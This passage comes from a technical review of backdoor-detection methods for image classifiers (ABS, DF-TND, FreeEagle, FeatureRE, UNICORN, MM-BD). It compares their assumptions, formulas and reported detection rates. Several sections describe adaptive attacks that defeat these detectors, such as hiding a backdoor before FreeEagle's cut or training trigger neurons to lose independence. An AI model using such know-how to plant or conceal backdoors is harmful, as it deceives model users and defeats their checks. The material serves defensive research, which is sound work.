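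Researchers could settle the question with models whose triggers they know. They would train both studies' networks with both sets of triggers at each poisoning rate, and first measure how much the trigger changes each channel. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) defines a suitable measure, the trigger-activated change:

TAC for channel k = average over pictures of ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x with trigger)‖

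where Fₖ is the channel's grid of activations and the bars stand for the length of the difference. A channel can change a lot without affecting the label, so the second step would test sufficiency. On clean pictures, the researchers would set the k most changed channels to the values they have with the trigger, leave the rest of the layer alone, and look for the smallest k that sends, say, 90% of the pictures to the target label. Trying other combinations of channels would guard against a poor ranking.

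In the example with 50 small contributions, k would be 20 if a rise of 20 is enough to change the label. It would be 2 for a backdoor that needs two neurons together, and 1 for a backdoor where any one of several neurons is enough. The test should cover every layer, because a backdoor may need many neurons in one layer and only one in the next.

If k were 1 at 50% poisoning and much larger in every layer at 1.5%, Qiu and colleagues' explanation would be right. If k were 1 at both rates, the one-neuron assumption would hold, and the failure would come from the ranking or the reconstruction. Starting the trigger search from the sufficient neuron would then show which of the two had failed.

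## Methods that examine groups of neurons or whole layers

The obvious way to find a backdoor that needs several neurons at once is to stimulate several at once. Liu and colleagues write that this would take little new code but would make the search much larger. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, and testing 20 values per neuron means testing 400 combinations per pair. Scanning all pairs takes about 41,000 times as many runs as scanning single neurons. If scanning single neurons takes 35 seconds, scanning pairs takes about 17 days and scanning triples takes more than a thousand years. For a backdoor made of small contributions from 50 neurons, there are about 10^116 possible groups.

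A scanner could save time by combining only neurons that already look promising. Liu and colleagues did this by summing several compromised neurons, but got no better triggers. This approach can also miss neurons that act jointly. When the target logit rises by min(a, b), the ordinary scan may find neither neuron, so the scanner would not combine them. Liu and colleagues leave to future work the problem of estimating which neurons interact without trying every combination.

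### Adjusting all the neurons together

Later methods use gradient descent to adjust many activations at once, so they don't need to list groups of neurons. A patch search likewise adjusts thousands of pixels without trying every patch.

This can work even when the target logit rises by min(a, b). Suppose the search starts with a at 3 and b at 1, so the logit has risen by 1. Raising a slightly has no effect, but raising b increases the logit, so the search raises b. Once b passes 3, raising a increases the logit instead. The search therefore raises the two activations in turn, without needing prior information that they belong together.

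A search over groups of neurons or whole layers has enough freedom to produce any label in any model, even a clean one. Each method therefore replaces the one-neuron assumption with another reason why a backdoored label should stand out.

DF-TND (2020) starts from images of random noise and changes them until hidden neurons respond strongly, then checks which logits have risen. It assumes that neurons involved in a backdoor will be among those that respond, and that they will raise the target label's logit. It needs no clean images, and because it changes the input rather than setting activations directly, it only produces activations that some input can cause.

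The *FreeEagle* team, which developed a competing method, found that DF-TND's results depended heavily on the network. For patch triggers that work on images from every class, DF-TND detected 76% of the trojaned ResNet-50 models, 23% of the GoogLeNet models and none of the VGG-16 models. The team suggests that deeper networks make it easier to reconstruct a good input from inner activations. That may be part of the reason, but the models also differed in their training data.

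### FreeEagle and the ideal state of a layer

FreeEagle also works without images, but it doesn't reconstruct an input. It cuts the network at an inner layer, such as the eighth layer of a VGG-16, and examines only the part after the cut. For each class c, it looks for activations r at the cut that minimise

error of the later layers in assigning label c to r + 0.005·‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of the list of activations. If the cut comes after a ReLU, no activation may be negative. The result is a sort of ideal frog or ideal truck, as the later layers would see it. FreeEagle runs the search twice per class and averages the two results.

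It then feeds each ideal state through the later layers and records the probabilities of the wrong labels. The reasoning is that a trigger can override a frog's features only if the later layers give those features less influence and trigger features more. Even without the trigger, an ideal frog should then get a slightly higher probability for the target label than for other wrong labels. For example, the target label might get 1% and another wrong label 0.001%, a difference that can be measured but doesn't change the classifier's answer.

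For each label, FreeEagle averages the probabilities it receives from the other classes' ideal states. The model's score compares the largest average with the quartiles Q1 and Q3, which cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the averages:

score = (largest average − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

If Q1 is 0.002, Q3 is 0.004 and the largest average is 0.006, the score is 1. If a backdoor raises the largest average to 0.02, the score is 8.

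A backdoor can also lower the score. Cats and dogs look alike, so even in a clean CIFAR-10 model the ideal dog gives "cat" a fairly high probability. If a weak backdoor raises a second label to a similar level, neither stands out. In the FreeEagle experiments, one clean VGG model scored 0.96, while two trojaned models scored 3.68 and 0.40. FreeEagle therefore measures how far the score is from a typical clean value, which is 1 for colour images. The distances for these three models are 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60.

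This correction means the method is not quite data-free, because it requires knowing the typical score of a clean model. The team also used 30% of its clean and trojaned models to set the alarm threshold. A user with one downloaded model of an unfamiliar kind would have to trust that these values apply to it.

The team trained thousands of models on four data sets, each with its own network. The table shows the range of detection rates across the data sets, with at most 5% of clean models flagged:

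| Trigger | FreeEagle | ABS | DF-TND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, works on every class | 97–99% | 37–71% | 0–76% |
| Pattern blended into the whole picture, every class | 73–99% | 22–64% | 0–32% |
| Filter, every class | 79–100% | 21–73% | 0–90% |
| Any of the three, chosen source classes only | 70–89% | 13–56% | 0–38% |

When the team pooled all the models and used a single threshold, FreeEagle found 65% of the trojaned ones, ABS 21% and DF-TND 11%.

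In the comparison with FreeEagle, ABS detected only 37% of VGG-16 models with patch triggers on CIFAR-10. This is surprisingly low, since the poisoning rate was 20% and ABS had done well on similar models in 2019. ABS also took only seven seconds per model, compared with 300 seconds for a VGG model in its original paper. Newer hardware explains some of the difference, but the comparison may also have used a lighter version of the ABS search, so it is weaker evidence that ABS fails than that FreeEagle works.

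FreeEagle looks for an outlier among the labels, which is difficult when there are only a few. An attacker can also place the backdoor before the cut, so that the early layers turn an image of a frog with the trigger into a representation that resembles an airplane's. This reduced detection to 44% on traffic signs and 43% on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, however, the trigger worked only about 5% of the time, apparently because the first ten layers are too few to hide a backdoor in.

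### FeatureRE and a mask over neurons

FeatureRE is closer to a many-neuron version of ABS. Wang and colleagues split the network at the last convolutional layer and combine a clean picture's activations a with a pattern t:

a′ = (1 − m)·a + m·t

This is the formula for stamping a patch, with neurons in place of pixels. The mask m selects the neurons to overwrite, and the search adjusts it until the later layers give the target label. By default the mask can cover at most 5% of the layer, or about 205 of 4,096 neurons.

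A second network, a UNet, transforms the clean pictures, and the pattern t is the average of the selected activations on these transformed pictures. The search adjusts the UNet along with the mask. The transformed pictures must stay close to the originals, and the selected activations must be nearly the same on all of them. The pattern therefore comes from activations that pictures can produce, which addresses the problem of confounding. A UNet can also represent contrast curves and warps, which the 12×3 matrix in ABS cannot.

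The selected activations must stay the same because of FeatureRE's central assumption. If a trigger works on every picture, it should give some group of neurons fixed values, whatever the other neurons do. In a layer with three neurons, the states where neuron α has the value 70 form a plane. If the trigger also fixes neuron β, the states form a line. Wang and colleagues call any such set a hyperplane, although it is one only when the mask selects a single neuron, as with the ridge in the ABS paper.

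To support this assumption, they trojaned ResNet18 models with six kinds of attack and used the real triggers to pick the 3% of neurons that mattered most. On most triggered pictures, the vector of these neurons' activations had a similar length. This result is weaker than the assumption, because vectors such as (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length but represent different states.

FeatureRE did better than ABS on the same models, particularly for complex triggers. Out of 20 trojaned CIFAR-10 models per attack, FeatureRE missed none with patches, 2 with filters, 2 with warps and 1 with triggers generated separately for each picture. ABS missed 2, 7, 9 and 17, respectively. FeatureRE raised one false alarm among the 20 clean models, while ABS raised none. Across all the models compared, including some trained on digits and traffic signs, FeatureRE correctly identified about 93% as clean or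 trojaned, and ABS about 77%.

The patch results also bear on the failures that Qiu and colleagues reported. The patch triggers were yellow squares of 3 by 3 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, and the poisoning rate was 5%, but ABS still found 18 of the 20 models. A poisoning rate below 11% doesn't by itself prevent ABS from finding a backdoor, even in a ResNet18.

A flexible search like this one could easily raise false alarms. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the limit on how much the pictures may change, the number of clean models flagged rose from none to three out of 20. They also use EX-RAY to filter out natural features. The search needs more images than ABS, which can run with one per class. Its accuracy dropped considerably with fewer than ten per class.

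An attacker who knows the method can train a model so that the trigger neurons no longer work independently of the rest of the layer. Against this attack, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give if half the models were clean. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 94.3% to 87.4% and the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%. Wang and colleagues see this loss as support for their assumption. But a buyer would notice the lower accuracy only if they knew how accurate the model should be, and a trigger that works 94% of the time is still very useful to an attacker.

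### UNICORN and the rest of the layer

The same group developed the idea further in *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023). They divide a layer's activations into a compromised part, which responds to the trigger, and a benign part, which responds to everything else. They assume the compromised part determines the answer whatever the benign part contains.

They tested this on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with a patch trigger. They kept the compromised part from triggered images, replaced the benign part using 100 random clean images, and ran the later layers on the mixture. The model still gave the target label 95.32% of the time, so the benign part had little influence, at least for a patch, which is the easiest kind of trigger. The test doesn't show whether the compromised part needs many neurons or one.

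UNICORN uses the same kind of mixture in its search. It takes the activations of a selected group of neurons, up to 10% of the layer, from a picture with the reconstructed trigger, and the rest from a different clean picture. The combination must produce the target label. ABS instead penalises changes to the rest of the layer.

The trigger itself is also more general. One UNet converts the picture into a new representation, the search stamps a mask and pattern there, and a second UNet converts the result back:

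x′ = Q( (1 − m)·P(x) + m·t )

P and Q are the two networks, and Q must approximately undo P when there is no trigger. If P and Q leave the picture unchanged, the trigger is an ordinary patch. If P arranges the picture by colour or texture, a small change in that representation can act as a filter over the whole image. The search also requires an SSIM score above 0.85 so that the frog stays recognisable.

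Removing the requirement about the rest of the layer made the reconstructed triggers much less effective. For one type of network, the share of pictures they worked on fell from 94% to 65%. But adding the same requirement to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy at detecting backdoors triggered by a filter only from 52.5% to 55%. Examining groups of neurons evidently isn't enough when the search can't produce that kind of trigger.

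With ten clean pictures per class, UNICORN correctly classified 95% of models for patch triggers, 97.5% for a filter and 92.5% for warps. Neural Cleanse scored 95%, 52.5% and 67.5%. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse, and the paper doesn't compare it with ABS. FeatureRE's results on the same three kinds of trigger are within about five points of UNICORN's, so UNICORN's more complicated search doesn't visibly improve detection much.

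### The largest margin between logits

MM-BD drops the search for neurons altogether and measures only how large a lead each label c can reach on any input x:

margin(c) = maxₓ [ logit of c on x − highest other logit on x ]

If the largest margins found for nine labels are between 20 and 30 and the tenth label's is 90, the tenth is suspect. This assumes that a trigger has to overcome the real content of any picture, so training makes an unusually large margin possible for the target label. The number of neurons that produce the margin doesn't matter. But the input that the search finds may not resemble a trigger, so the method doesn't provide a pattern to stamp on clean pictures as a check.

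Li and colleagues adapted the idea to spiking networks in 2025. A spiking network usually scores a label by the share of time steps at which that label's neuron spikes. With ten time steps, this score can take only 11 values, which is probably too coarse for measuring margins. They therefore use the neuron's membrane potential, the internal value that builds up before a spike, averaged over time.

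Li and colleagues report that this version named the correct target label in 100% of cases on three data sets, without using any data. Their version of ABS had managed 3 out of 90. In one trojaned gesture-recognition model, the target label's membrane potential was clearly above the others even on clean recordings, while no label stood out in a clean model. FreeEagle looks for the same kind of bias. They acknowledge that their detector needs additional information to handle natural backdoors and attacks in which every class has its own target label, because no single label stands out in such attacks.

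### How the methods compare

| Method | What it takes as a sign of a backdoor | Clean images | Returns a trigger | Result alongside ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | Exciting hidden neurons raises one logit | None | A changed noise image | Found 11% of trojaned models; ABS 21% |
| FreeEagle | Other classes' ideal states favour one label | None | No | Found 65% of trojaned models; ABS 21% |
| FeatureRE | Fixed values in a group of neurons force one label | Ten per class | Yes | 93% of all models correct; ABS 77% |
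| UNICORN | A group of neurons forces one label whatever the rest contains | Ten per class | Yes | No comparison |
| MM-BD | One label can reach an unusually large lead | None | No | Spiking version named every target label; ABS 3 of 90 |

The developers of each winning method ran these comparisons themselves. The comparisons also used different measures, so the percentages in one row can't be compared with those in another.

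The FreeEagle, FeatureRE and UNICORN experiments provide little evidence about distributed backdoors, because they use standard attacks and none of them measures how many neurons a backdoor needs.

The FreeEagle team suggests that a blended pattern reaches more inner neurons than a patch, so each neuron needs a weaker link to the target label. If so, ABS should do worse on blended patterns than on patches. ABS did worse on all four data sets when the trigger worked only on chosen source classes, but on only two of the four when the trigger worked on every class. These results give the idea some support but don't measure it directly.

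The masks in FeatureRE and UNICORN still assume that the backdoor fits into a limited set of neurons. A backdoor that uses 50 of 4,096 neurons fits easily, but one that uses a direction spread evenly over 768 activations does not. Such a direction is possible in the vision transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied. A 5% mask would cover 38 of the 768 activations and capture about 22% of the direction's length. UNICORN's theory allows for any direction, but its search uses a mask. FreeEagle and MM-BD do not have this limit because they examine the backdoor's effect on the labels rather than the neurons that cause it.

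A more direct test would be to run all these methods on the backdoored models that ABS could not tell from clean ones, which Qiu and colleagues trained to have weights very close to a clean model's. If FeatureRE found the backdoors, the size of its mask would give a first estimate of how many neurons are involved. If only FreeEagle or MM-BD found them, it would be more likely that the backdoors are spread across too many neurons for any small mask to cover.
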